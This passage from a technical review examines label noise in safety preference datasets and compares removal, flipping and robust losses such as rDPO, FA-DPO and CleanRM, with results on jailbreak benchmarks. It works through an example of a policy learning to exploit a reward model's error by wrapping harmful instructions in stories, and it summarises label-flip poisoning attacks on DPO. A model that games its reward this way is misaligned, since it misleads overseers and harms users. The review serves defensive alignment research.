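The benchmark's results on HH-RLHF fit the thresholds above. For pairs flagged by a majority, removal scored highest, then flipping, then no cleaning, which is the order expected if 50% to 75% of the flagged labels are reversed. For pairs that all six models opposed, flipping scored highest, as expected if more than 75% are reversed. The two results are consistent with each other, since a unanimous vote should be right more often than a majority vote.

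On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs whose labels a majority of the six judges opposed raised the score from 6.318 to 8.478, but removing only those that all six opposed lowered it to 3.273. The unanimous pairs are a subset of the majority pairs, and their labels should be the most doubtful. By the thresholds, under 25% of the unanimous flags would be wrong, compared with 25% to 50% of the majority flags. Neither the sources of unreliability nor the advantage of several judges explains why removing the unanimous pairs lowered the score.

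The scoring model probably did not cause the low score, because two other reward models also scored the policy trained after unanimous removal much lower than the one trained on uncleaned data. Three of the four voting results on this dataset fall between 3.17 and 3.28, which could indicate a shared fault in training or data preparation. Repeating the runs would help test this, but Yeh and Li report scores from the other reward models instead of error bars.

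The 3.179 for flipping by majority vote is one of these three results, so it is a poor estimate of how much harm flipping does. The other detectors give more believable figures. Flipping lowered the PKU-SafeRLHF score by 0.2 points with the reward gap, 0.6 with GPT-4o and 1.1 with instruction-following difficulty.

Scores also vary considerably for reasons unrelated to cleaning. The 2024 study trained the same base model on uncleaned HH-RLHF with DPO and used the same scoring model, but got 5.30, compared with 6.001 in the other paper. The two papers differ in at least one training setting, the batch size. Differences of a few tenths of a point in the table are therefore weak evidence.

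### What the scores measure

The benchmark also reports a win-tie rate, the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o judged the cleaned policy's answer at least as good as the uncleaned policy's. Because ties count as successes, two equally good policies would score (1 + t)/2, where t is the share of ties, or 60% when a fifth of the comparisons are ties. On UltraFeedback, flipping the pairs flagged by the reward gap left the average score almost unchanged, but the win-tie rate was still 69%. A rate of 55% or 60% could therefore mean that cleaning made the policy worse.

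The win-tie rate and the average score sometimes conflict. When Yeh and Li used a training algorithm called CPO on HelpSteer2, removal by majority vote had a win-tie rate of 70.5%, but the average score fell from 6.920 to 4.305.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a clearer measure that counts a tie as half a win, so a 50% win rate means no difference. In its tests on UltraFeedback prompts, DPO had a win rate against DPO with clean labels of 45.9% when 10% of its labels were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were flipped.

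Neither of the benchmark's measures tests safety. The average score reflects general preferences, which can differ sharply from harmlessness labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a reward model only on harmlessness and red-teaming pairs from HH-RLHF. It was right 41.9% of the time on a test of general human preferences, worse than guessing. A general reward model can therefore score the rejected response higher even when the harmlessness label is correct. In the 2024 study, a majority of the eight-model committee disagreed with 39% of the labels in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 21% in the helpfulness part.

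The scoring model may also rate responses much as the committee does. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Three of the six models on Yeh and Li's committee are versions of Gemma 2 27B. Removing the pairs whose labels conflict with such a committee's ratings could raise the score simply by bringing the data closer to the scoring model's own ratings.

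Checking the flags against true labels would settle much of this, but none of the four datasets includes true labels. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they cannot measure how many errors each method finds or how many correct labels it flags, and they suggest building a benchmark with partly verified labels.

### Experiments in which flipping helped

Wang and colleagues got an improvement from flipping, but in a different kind of experiment. They did not compare flipping with removal, and they measured the accuracy of reward models trained only on the flipped pairs, not the quality of a policy's answers.

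They also trained reward models on the whole dataset, where the benefit of flipping or softening labels depended on the test labels. The model trained without flipping did better on the original validation labels. The models trained with flipped or softened labels had steadier accuracy on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the annotators. When Yeh and Li flipped pairs by reward gap and trained a policy on HH-RLHF, the policy's average score fell from 6.001 to 5.248.

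The 2024 study compared flipping with removal, and flipping scored higher. For pairs that all eight reward models opposed, flipping scored 6.00 and removal 5.49. For pairs that at least five opposed, the scores were 7.40 and 7.14. The researchers' reading of a small sample also supports flipping the unanimous cases. Among those where at least two of the three annotators also preferred the rejected response, 64% were clear mistakes.

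Yeh and colleagues then combined the three treatments. They flipped the pairs that all eight models opposed, removed harmlessness pairs with little support, where both responses were often bad, and kept pairs that seemed to reflect differences in taste. The combined rule scored 7.32, slightly below the 7.40 from flipping every pair that five or more models opposed. It makes more sense for safety data, but these scores are no reason to prefer it.

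The strongest case for flipping comes from Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI, who cleaned millions of public preference pairs of all kinds. They trained one reward model only on labels that people had carefully verified and another on labels from language models that had seen similar verified examples. They then asked people whether they agreed with the new order in random samples of flipped pairs.

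| Reward models that chose the flips | People agreed with the flip |
|---|---|
| Two older public models, used separately | 57% and 61% |
| The two older models together | 60% |
| Model trained on labels from guided language models | 79% |
| Model trained on human-verified labels | 88% |
| Both new models together | 92% |

By the thresholds above, the older models' flags are accurate enough to justify removing pairs but not flipping them, while the new models' flags are accurate enough to justify flipping. The training results are consistent with this. When human-verified labels guided the cleaning, adding flipped pairs raised the average benchmark score by 2.0 to 5.2 points over the nine stages of the process. Without human guidance, adding flipped pairs lowered the score in seven of the nine stages and never raised it by more than 0.3 points.

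The safety results are less clear. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, adding flipped pairs raised accuracy on the harmlessness part of one benchmark from 82.8% to 86.6%. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, accuracy rose only from 96.7% to 97.3%, or about three items. The human work was also substantial, taking fewer than 20 annotators roughly nine months at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

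### How much to remove

Some detectors only rank pairs, so the trainer has to choose how many to remove. Yeh and Li tried four ratios for two of their methods and concluded that the best ratio is between 20% and 30%. The table shows the average scores for removal by reward gap.

| Dataset | None removed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.001 | 6.143 | 5.931 | 6.333 | 6.057 |
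| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 3.992 | 3.889 | 3.842 | 3.731 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 5.998 | 6.482 | 5.884 | 5.870 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 5.657 | 6.534 | 6.401 | 6.544 |

These numbers do not support a general rule. On UltraFeedback, every removal lowered the score. On HelpSteer2, removing 10% lowered the score by almost a point and removing another 10% restored it, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the labels. Across both methods, the best average score was at 20% or 30% in only three of eight cases. Yeh and Li note that their range matches the known noise in HH-RLHF, but the 25% they refer to is only the share of pairs with negative reward gaps. For comparison, SAFER's reward models did best on safety with only 4% of their pairs removed.

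Removing too much is especially risky for rare kinds of request. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 pairs includes 200 harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process, and the helpful answer is correctly labelled as preferred in each. A detector that associates refusals with safety might flag 60% of these pairs and 5% of the rest. Removing every flagged pair would shrink the dataset by about 6%, but it would eliminate 120 of the 200 pairs that teach the model not to over-refuse. The value formula does not account for this loss because it treats all pairs as interchangeable. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning can remove minority viewpoints in the same way.

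A trainer can estimate p by having people check a random sample of flagged pairs against a written safety standard, with "both harmful" and "no clear difference" among the possible answers. A sample of 200 estimates p to within about six or seven percentage points, enough to tell 50% from 90%. Each important type of request needs its own sample, because a detector may be right about most weapons questions but wrong about most harmless questions that contain alarming words. In that case, the trainer could flip the flagged pairs in the first group and keep those in the second.

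## Correcting the training loss instead of the labels

A trainer can keep every label and change the loss to allow for a certain rate of error. Unlike removing or flipping pairs, this doesn't require deciding which labels are probably wrong. The main difficulty is getting a good estimate of the error rate.

### Label smoothing

The simplest change is label smoothing, which treats every recorded label as slightly uncertain. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, give the loss for a reward model:

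loss = −(1 − α) log σ(gap) − α log σ(−gap)

Here gap is the reward gap, and α is a small number the trainer chooses, such as 0.1. The first term is the usual loss and the second is the loss for the opposite label. The same formula works for DPO, with the gap computed from the policy's own probabilities. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) discusses this version as conservative DPO, or cDPO.

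Smoothing subtracts α from the gradient weight, which becomes 1 − σ(gap) − α. With α at 0.1, the weight reaches zero at a gap of 2.20, and beyond that point training reduces the gap. This limits how confident the model can become in a wrong label it has memorised.

However, smoothing further shrinks a gap that label noise has already reduced. In the first section's example, 10% random flips shrank the gap from 2.94 to 1.82, and smoothing with α = 0.1 shrinks it to 1.31. Chowdhury and colleagues describe this as bias, because the smoothed loss on noisy labels does not average out to the ordinary loss on clean ones.

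Wang and colleagues also set the smoothing separately for each pair, using σ(average gap across ten models) as the target probability for the recorded label. The earlier pair about studying for a test gets a target of 0.3%, which almost flips the label. The pair about running gets a target of 50%, so the model learns to score its two responses equally. Like other methods based on the reward gap, this one can reverse correct labels that contradict an error most annotators share.

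*Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety signal to set the smoothing instead. Simple classifiers read the policy's internal activations at every layer, and their combined score measures how much safer the chosen response looks than the rejected one. (The printed formula applies this score to the wrong label, presumably by mistake.) The team trained Llama 2 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and measured the share of unsafe answers on three benchmarks, averaged over two moderation models. The share was 25.7% with ordinary DPO, 22.8% with DPO on new pairs ranked by the safety signal, and 21.4% when smoothing was added, so most of the improvement came from the new pairs.

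### A loss that is right on average

If the noise rates are known, a different formula removes the bias. It is easiest to derive for single responses, labelled 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Let μ be the probability that a true 1 is recorded as 0, and ν the probability that a true 0 is recorded as 1. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ be the model's ordinary losses on a response if its label is 1 or 0. The aim is to find two corrected losses, L₁ for a recorded 1 and L₀ for a recorded 0, whose average equals the clean loss whichever label is true:

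(1 − μ)L₁ + μL₀ = ℓ₁  (true label 1)

νL₁ + (1 − ν)L₀ = ℓ₀  (true label 0)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ν and the second by μ, then subtracting, eliminates L₀. The same steps with the other two factors eliminate L₁:

L₁ = [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

L₀ = [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, so the denominator is 0.6. Then L₁ is 1.167ℓ₁ − 0.167ℓ₀ and L₀ is 1.5ℓ₀ − 0.5ℓ₁. For a truly safe response the average is

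0.9(1.167ℓ₁ − 0.167ℓ₀) + 0.1(1.5ℓ₀ − 0.5ℓ₁) = ℓ₁

and for a truly unsafe one it is

0.3(1.167ℓ₁ − 0.167ℓ₀) + 0.7(1.5ℓ₀ − 0.5ℓ₁) = ℓ₀

The table shows the numbers for a model that gives a response a 90% probability of being safe.

| True label | Clean loss | Average loss on noisy labels | Average corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.105 |
| Unsafe | 2.303 | 1.643 | 2.303 |

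For preference pairs in random order, there is no reason for errors to favour the first or the second response, so μ and ν both equal the noise rate ε. The corrected loss is then

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

Chowdhury and colleagues call this robust DPO, or rDPO. Apart from the denominator, it differs from label smoothing only in having a minus sign instead of a plus. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the policy and its data, the trained policy's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε). That factor is 1.25 at a noise rate of 10%, 2.5 at 30% and 10 at 45%. The correction removes the bias, but training still needs more data to make up for the noise.

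### Where the correction breaks down

As μ + ν approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the corrected losses become very large. In the next table, μ stays at 0.1 while ν increases. The response is truly safe, and the model again rates it as 90% likely to be safe.

| ν | Loss if recorded safe (90% of the time) | Loss if recorded unsafe (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.26 | 3.40 | 0.105 |
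| 0.70 | −0.99 | 9.99 | 0.105 |
| 0.85 | −4.29 | 39.66 | 0.105 |
| 0.89 | −21.87 | 197.86 | 0.105 |

The corrected loss is still right on average, but in the last row a single unlucky label outweighs nine others. A small error in the estimated rates can also make training push the model in the wrong direction. If ν is really 0.85 and the trainer estimates 0.91, for example, the denominator turns negative. When μ + ν is exactly 1, safe and unsafe responses are equally likely to be recorded as safe, so no formula can recover any information about safety from the labels.

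The negative losses in the table are a problem even at moderate noise rates. As the model becomes certain of a recorded label, the subtracted term grows without limit, so the corrected loss falls towards minus infinity. A network large enough to memorise its training set can keep lowering the loss by becoming certain of every recorded label, including the wrong ones. The label smoothing loss, by contrast, is lowest at a finite reward gap, so stopping training early matters more with the unbiased loss.

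The two methods also behave differently when the assumed noise rate is too high. If 86% of recorded labels favour the safer response, the unbiased loss has no finite solution for an assumed rate above 14%, because noise at that rate would leave fewer than 86% of labels favouring that response. Too much label smoothing only shrinks the gap between the two responses' rewards. This difference matters because published estimates of the noise rate vary widely. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes another robust loss, cites estimates of preference noise from 20% to 40%.

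### Why one rate is not enough

Correcting the loss using the right overall noise rate can still make things worse if the noise is sample-wise (its rate differs from one example to the next). In the earlier dataset of 10,000 pairs, all 1,000 wrong labels are among the 1,250 fiction requests. A trainer who knows only the overall rate would correct every pair for 10% noise.

| Pairs | Fitted gap, no correction | Corrected for 10% noise everywhere | Corrected for each group's own rate |
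|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 fiction requests (80% noise) | −1.21 | −1.64 | 2.94 |
| The other 8,750 (no noise) | 2.94 | grows without limit | 2.94 |

Using a single rate strengthens the reward model's preference for harmful stories and makes it overconfident about everything else. Using the correct rate for each group fixes both problems.

Unfortunately, noisy labels alone do not reveal those rates. For any one response, even an unlimited supply of labels would give only the probability of recording a 1, and that depends on three unknowns:

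recorded share = (1 − μ − ν) × true share + ν

Among the fiction pairs, 23% of the labels favour the refusal. That could mean 95% of careful annotators prefer the refusal and 80% of the labels are wrong, or that only 23% prefer it and every label is right. Docta's estimate of a global transition matrix avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the same error rates apply to every text. Without that assumption, a trainer needs either another restriction on the noise or some trusted labels.

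### FA-DPO: predicting which pairs were flipped

*When Human Preferences Flip*, which the AAAI conference published in March 2026, restricts the noise. Its method, FA-DPO, assumes that an annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that something external, such as a distraction, then flips the label with a probability that depends on the pair. If p is the policy's probability for the recorded label and ε is this pair's flip probability, the loss is

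loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the recorded label after any flip. This approach, called forward correction, adds the noise to the model's prediction instead of subtracting it from the loss, so the loss never becomes negative.

FA-DPO estimates ε by logistic regression on six numbers: the average and the difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the policy, and implicit rewards. The differences are absolute values, so swapping the responses doesn't change the estimate. Training starts with the flip estimator and then alternates between it and the policy.

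The table compares gradient weights when the noise rate is 10%.

| Loss | Gap 2 | Gap −2 | Gap −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| cDPO (label smoothing) | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| rDPO (unbiased) | 0.24 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| FA-DPO | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

Only FA-DPO gives a label less weight as the model becomes more confident that the label is wrong. The drawback is that correct labels on unusual kinds of requests also lose weight.

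To test the method, the researchers flipped labels in two general preference datasets. They scored each pair with a randomly initialised logistic formula, based on the kinds of features listed above, and flipped the pairs that scored over 0.8. FA-DPO could use only the length features to estimate the flips. The table shows the percentage of clean test pairs that a small policy, Pythia-1B, ordered correctly after training on HH_Golden.

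| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| cDPO | 99.2 | 93.2 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 60.9 |
| rDPO | 96.8 | 96.7 | 87.8 | 73.7 | 56.8 |
| FA-DPO | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |

At the higher flip rates, DPO's accuracy is close to 100% minus the share of flipped labels. We would expect this if the policy learned the reversed preference wherever the formula had reversed it, as a reward model would for the fiction requests. rDPO's single-rate correction helped at flip rates of 10% and 20% but not at 40%.

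FA-DPO's near-perfect scores come from a test that favours it, because a logistic formula produced the flips and FA-DPO fits a logistic formula to find them. Annotators who think that fiction is harmless would not make more mistakes on longer pairs, so their mistakes might not be detectable from any of the six numbers. The other dataset, UltraFeedback, provides a more realistic test when its original labels are used with no added flips. Accuracy rose from 68.2% with DPO to 73.1% with FA-DPO, but the trained policy's answers won no more often in comparisons.

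The theory also doesn't cover the real situation, in which FA-DPO's preferences and flip probabilities both start out wrong. One proof shows that FA-DPO learns the right preferences if its flip probabilities are right, and another shows that it learns the right flip probabilities if its preferences are right.

*RE-PO*, a more recent method published at ICLR, does not require choosing features. It alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and retraining the model with those probabilities as weights. It raised win rates on a general chat benchmark by up to 7%. However, it could still miss errors that many annotators share, because the probabilities come from the model being trained.

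### SelectiveRM: leaving some examples unmatched

Pan and colleagues, who warned about memorised labels, propose a remedy called SelectiveRM in the same paper. It uses optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

Suppose two bakeries have ten loaves each and two shops need ten each. A loaf from the first bakery costs £1 to send to the first shop and £4 to the second. A loaf from the second bakery costs £2 to send to the first shop and £3 to the second. The total is £40 if the first bakery supplies the first shop and the second bakery supplies the second, and £60 if they swap shops. The first plan is optimal, and its £40 cost measures how far apart supply and demand are.

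In SelectiveRM, the bakeries are responses with their recorded labels, and the shops are the same responses with the reward model's predictions. The penalty for matching a bakery to a shop is the distance between their embeddings plus the loss the shop's prediction would have if the bakery's label were correct. Training adjusts the predictions to lower the total penalty. A small example has three similar refusals, one of them mislabelled, and a set of burglary tips.

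| Response | Recorded label | Predicted probability of "safe" | Cost of matching it to its own prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A | Safe | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Refusal B | Safe | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Refusal C | Unsafe | 0.9 | 2.30 |
| Burglary tips | Unsafe | 0.1 | 0.11 |

Refusal C's label would fit the prediction for the burglary tips better, but the tips would then have to be matched with a refusal's prediction, which would raise the total mismatch. An ordinary transport plan must match every example, so it includes refusal C's mismatch of 2.30, and training pushes the model to rate refusal C as unsafe. SelectiveRM uses partial transport, which matches only a set share of the examples. If the share is 75%, the plan with the lowest total mismatch leaves out refusal C, and its label has no effect on that training step. SelectiveRM recalculates the plan at every step, so an example left out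 early can return later.

Pan and colleagues set the share to 1 minus the noise rate, which they estimate with Cleanlab. SelectiveRM can select which examples to ignore, but it still needs an estimate of how many to ignore across the whole dataset.

Pan and colleagues measured the results with R², a score based on squared error that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average label. On PKU-SafeRLHF with 20% of labels flipped in each direction, R² rose from 0.642 without correction to 0.772 with SelectiveRM. A version that could leave examples out but did not use the embeddings reached 0.751, so most of the gain came from dropping labels that were far from the model's predictions. This makes SelectiveRM close to filtering by reward gap during training, and it should fail on the fiction requests for the same reason. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption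 may not hold when errors follow a systematic pattern.

### CleanRM: fitting the rates to trusted labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates μ and ν separately for every response, using a trusted set to supply the information that noisy labels lack. It then puts the estimates into the unbiased loss.

A small network reads the embedding of a response and predicts its two rates. The method then converts the recorded label r, which is 0 or 1, into an estimate of the true one:

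recovered label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a recorded 1 becomes 1.17 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. Neither value is a possible label, but they average to the true label. The average is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 1, for truly safe responses and 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 0, for truly unsafe ones.

Next, optimal transport matches the responses and their recovered labels to trusted responses and labels. Its objective again combines the distance between embeddings with the disagreement between labels. Training adjusts the predicted rates to reduce this objective, so that recovered labels resemble the trusted labels of similar responses. The reward model then trains on all the noisy data with the corrected loss.

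Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels as the trusted set and added errors to the rest. The table shows R² on PKU-SafeRLHF, measured on labels without added errors.

| Method | Trusted labels | R² |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | 0.652 |
| Global rates from neighbouring labels, as in Docta | No | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, which curates labels with a small reference set | Yes | 0.771 |
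| CleanRM with one global rate | Yes | 0.689 |
| CleanRM's rates with forward correction | Yes | 0.735 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.803 |

Replacing CleanRM's separate noise rates with one global rate removed three quarters of its advantage over no correction, which supports the argument that a single rate fits sample-wise noise poorly. Replacing the unbiased loss with forward correction removed almost half of the advantage. The second result is more surprising because both losses should lead to the same model when the rates are right and there is enough data. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to bias in forward correction on limited data.

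TrainRef is the fairest comparison, since it also uses trusted labels. CleanRM's lead over it was 0.032 in the main test but only 0.010 to 0.017 with four other base models, and the tables do not show how much results vary between training runs. They also include no results for a model trained only on the trusted labels. If the training set had the 118,251 responses that the SelectiveRM paper lists for PKU-SafeRLHF, the trusted 5% would be about 5,900 labels, perhaps enough to train a decent reward model without any noisy data. CleanRM did not seem to need that many, though, since its R² stayed above 0.80 with a fifth of the trusted set and 20% noise.

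### How far the results carry over

A higher R² doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model ranks responses better. A model that gives every safe response a probability of 0.7 and every unsafe one 0.3 ranks them perfectly, but its R² on a balanced test set is only 0.64, about the same as the uncorrected model's. Random noise pulls predictions towards the middle, so part of CleanRM's gain may come from restoring the model's confidence, which doesn't change which response scores higher. Ranking accuracy would show whether CleanRM ranks responses better, but the paper reports only R² and two other measures of prediction error. Five other methods did better than CleanRM on one of these, mean absolute error.

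The noise is also artificial. Pan and colleagues trained a reward model on the original labels and used its predicted probabilities to set each label's chance of being flipped. The error rates therefore depend on something a similar network can learn from the same text. Human errors may depend on things that aren't in the text, such as who labelled the response or how tired they were. The "clean" labels, including those in the trusted set, are the dataset's original labels, with any mistakes they already contained.

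The SelectiveRM paper makes those labels by splitting severity ratings from 0 to 3 into two classes at the median and assigning 1 to the ratings above it. More harmful responses therefore get the higher label, so the scores have to be reversed before they can serve as rewards. Two classes also cannot record that one harmful response is worse than another, as many PKU-SafeRLHF pairs do.

The proof that CleanRM finds the true rates makes demanding assumptions about the trusted set. Every response must have trusted examples close to it, and both true labels must occur among those examples. A trusted set without fiction requests would break the first condition, and CleanRM would have to extrapolate the rates for fiction from other kinds of request. The proof also treats the recovered label as an average over many possible labels, but in practice each response has only one label.

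CleanRM handles only single responses, and Pan and colleagues leave preference pairs to future work. rDPO already applies the corrected loss to pairs. Estimating a separate error rate for each pair is harder, because an embedding may not capture the order of the two responses, a problem Docta could also have. A trainer could instead use checked samples to estimate one rate for each kind of request. The rate for fiction requests is 80%, so the corrected loss pushes the model towards the opposite of the recorded label, much as flipping the pairs would.

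## What cleaning changes in the safety of trained policies

Users talk to the policy, so cleaning makes them safer only if it changes what the policy writes. Most of the experiments described so far test only the reward model. A reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to the policy's behaviour, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, and the reward model may have scored some of those wrongly.

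### How a small scoring error grows

Suppose a user asks for help with a crime. Before reinforcement learning, the policy refuses 90% of the time, gives plain instructions 9% of the time and writes the instructions as a story 1% of the time. The reward model was trained on mislabelled fiction requests, so it scores refusals 3, plain instructions 0 and stories 5. If we compare refusals with harmful answers drawn from this policy, the reward model correctly scores the refusal higher in 90% of the pairs.

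The exact solution in the first section multiplies the starting policy's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1, where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

| | Refusals | Plain instructions | Instructions as a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| β = 1 | 92% | under 1% | 8% |
| β = 0.5 | 62% | under 1% | 38% |
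| β = 0.25 | 3% | under 1% | 97% |

The policy becomes slightly safer under a strong penalty, because the plain instructions almost disappear, but under a weak penalty it nearly always writes the harmful story. The reward model is the same in every row, so a short or cautious training run can look successful even when the policy would learn to exploit the reward model's error in a longer one.

A general quality test may also miss the problem. When Shi and colleagues flipped the labels that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, their reward models kept their chat performance while their safety scores fell.

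### How much random noise training tolerates

Experiments from 2024 are more reassuring, but they mostly tested scattered errors. Shen and colleagues flipped random labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong.

Their figures for 30% noise show a larger loss than that suggests. The models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF kept between 84.9% and 94.4% of their peak accuracy, but random guessing is right half the time. If a model with a peak accuracy of 80% kept 84.9% of it, its accuracy would fall to about 68%, and it would lose two fifths of its advantage over guessing.

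The loss in accuracy is roughly as large as the first section's algebra predicts. At 30% noise, a dataset gives about as clear a signal as a clean dataset one-sixth its size, so the noise is equivalent to losing 2.6 doublings of data. Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of PKU-SafeRLHF raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7% on average, which gives an expected loss of 6% to 12%, compared with actual losses of 6% to 15%.

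In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how label noise affects the trained policy. They used DPO to train a small model to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful replies. A much larger reward model supplied the "true" preferences, so they could control exactly how many labels were wrong. They measured how often the trained policy's response beat the starting model's.

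Adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. This also fits the algebra, since the number of pairs needed for an equally clear signal rises steeply at high noise rates. At 40% noise, it is 25 times the number needed with clean labels. At 45% noise, the trained policy still won more than half the comparisons.

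Gao and colleagues tried three types of noise: random flips, errors that were more common on close calls, and random errors in the scores behind the labels. They found that all three did about the same harm at the same noise rate, and concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. But none of the three makes wrong labels outnumber right ones on a recognisable kind of request, as happens in the fiction example, so their conclusion does not conflict with the damage that a few concentrated errors can do.

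They also tried removing pairs whose two responses had similar scores. Removing over half the pairs this way improved the policy under the second and third types of noise but not under random flips, because random flips are as common in clear-cut pairs as in close ones. The filter used the same large reward model that defined the true preferences, so the benefit would probably be smaller in practice.

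Neither task tests safety. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) comes closer. It flips up to 40% of the labels used in safety training and tests the policies on clean data. The win rate of ordinary DPO fell markedly as noise increased. At every noise rate, the best method was a version of ShaPO, the paper's own method, that uses an outside reward model. That reward model does not depend on the flipped labels, so part of this version's advantage probably comes from having a second source of information. The win rate doesn't measure how many of the policy's answers were harmful.

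Deliberate attacks are the extreme case of concentrated errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who chooses which labels to flip to steer the policy. Its two defences rely on a result from another 2026 paper that flipping a pair changes its DPO gradient by an amount that does not depend on the model's current parameters. This is partly because the right and wrong labels push in opposite directions, with weights (given in the first section) that add up to 1 at any gap. A trainer can therefore calculate before training which flips would do the most damage.

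The first defence, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the highest potential impact without checking whether their labels are wrong. This limits the damage an attacker can do, but it could also remove correctly labelled pairs that teach the policy a lot about safety. A softer version keeps every pair and gives the high-impact ones less weight.

### Safety scores after correcting the loss

The most direct evidence that noise correction makes policies safer comes from the CleanRM and SelectiveRM papers. In both, Pan and colleagues added errors to PKU-SafeRLHF labels, trained reward models with and without correction, and used each reward model to train a policy with GRPO. In GRPO, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt (four in these experiments), and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

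They tested the policies on three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training:

- HarmBench: 2,000 harmful requests in jailbreak templates written by people.
- FFT: requests for toxic content, also in jailbreak templates. FFT has other parts, on factuality and fairness, which the tests left out.
- DAN ("Do Anything Now"): 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared on sites such as Reddit and Discord by December 2023.

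The table shows the percentage of responses that a judge model rated safe. The first eight rows come from the CleanRM paper and the last four from the SelectiveRM paper.

| Policy | Correction | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 66.5 | 28.7 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | SelectiveRM | 72.7 | 43.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | TrainRef | 74.9 | 44.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | CleanRM | 79.4 | 51.5 | 75.0 |
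| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 52.2 | 39.9 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SelectiveRM | 64.8 | 54.4 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TrainRef | 66.7 | 55.9 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CleanRM | 69.6 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 72.7 | 21.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SelectiveRM | 74.5 | 26.8 | 68.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 95.3 | 78.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | SelectiveRM | 96.5 | 82.0 | 79.5 |

CleanRM's gains on HarmBench are far larger than sampling error. For Qwen3-8B, the gain of 12.9 points amounts to 258 more safe responses and 39% fewer unsafe ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe responses fell by 36%. But the Qwen3-8B policy trained with CleanRM still gave unsafe responses to almost half the FFT prompts.

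The smaller differences are harder to trust, because neither paper reports how much the scores vary between training runs. Kumar and colleagues trained each of their DPO policies three times with different random seeds, and for Qwen3-8B the harmful response rate on one benchmark had a standard deviation of 10 points. GRPO results may vary less, but variation on that scale could explain CleanRM's 4.5-point lead over TrainRef on HarmBench, or SelectiveRM's 1.8-point gain with Qwen2.5-7B.

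Across methods, however, reward models with higher R² on PKU-SafeRLHF produce safer policies. The CleanRM paper compares six reward models, including the uncorrected one, and their order by R² matches the order of their policies by safety on all three tests and for both base models. The four reward models in the SelectiveRM paper show the same pattern. Chance alone would rarely produce such agreement, although the tests are similar and the comparisons are not independent.

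The safer policies suggest that the corrected reward models rank responses better and are not just more confident. Standard GRPO rescales the scores within each group to the same spread, so greater confidence would have little effect by itself. This partly answers the objection that the R² results could reflect restored confidence rather than better ranking.

R² is much less useful for predicting the size of the gain. SelectiveRM raised R² by 0.12 in the CleanRM paper and by 0.13 in its own. Policies trained with it gained 6.2 and 12.6 points on HarmBench in the first paper, but only 1.8 and 1.2 in the second. Llama 2 had little room to improve, but Qwen2.5-7B was unsafe on 27% of the prompts without correction and still gained little. The two papers also used different judge models and different methods of adding noise.

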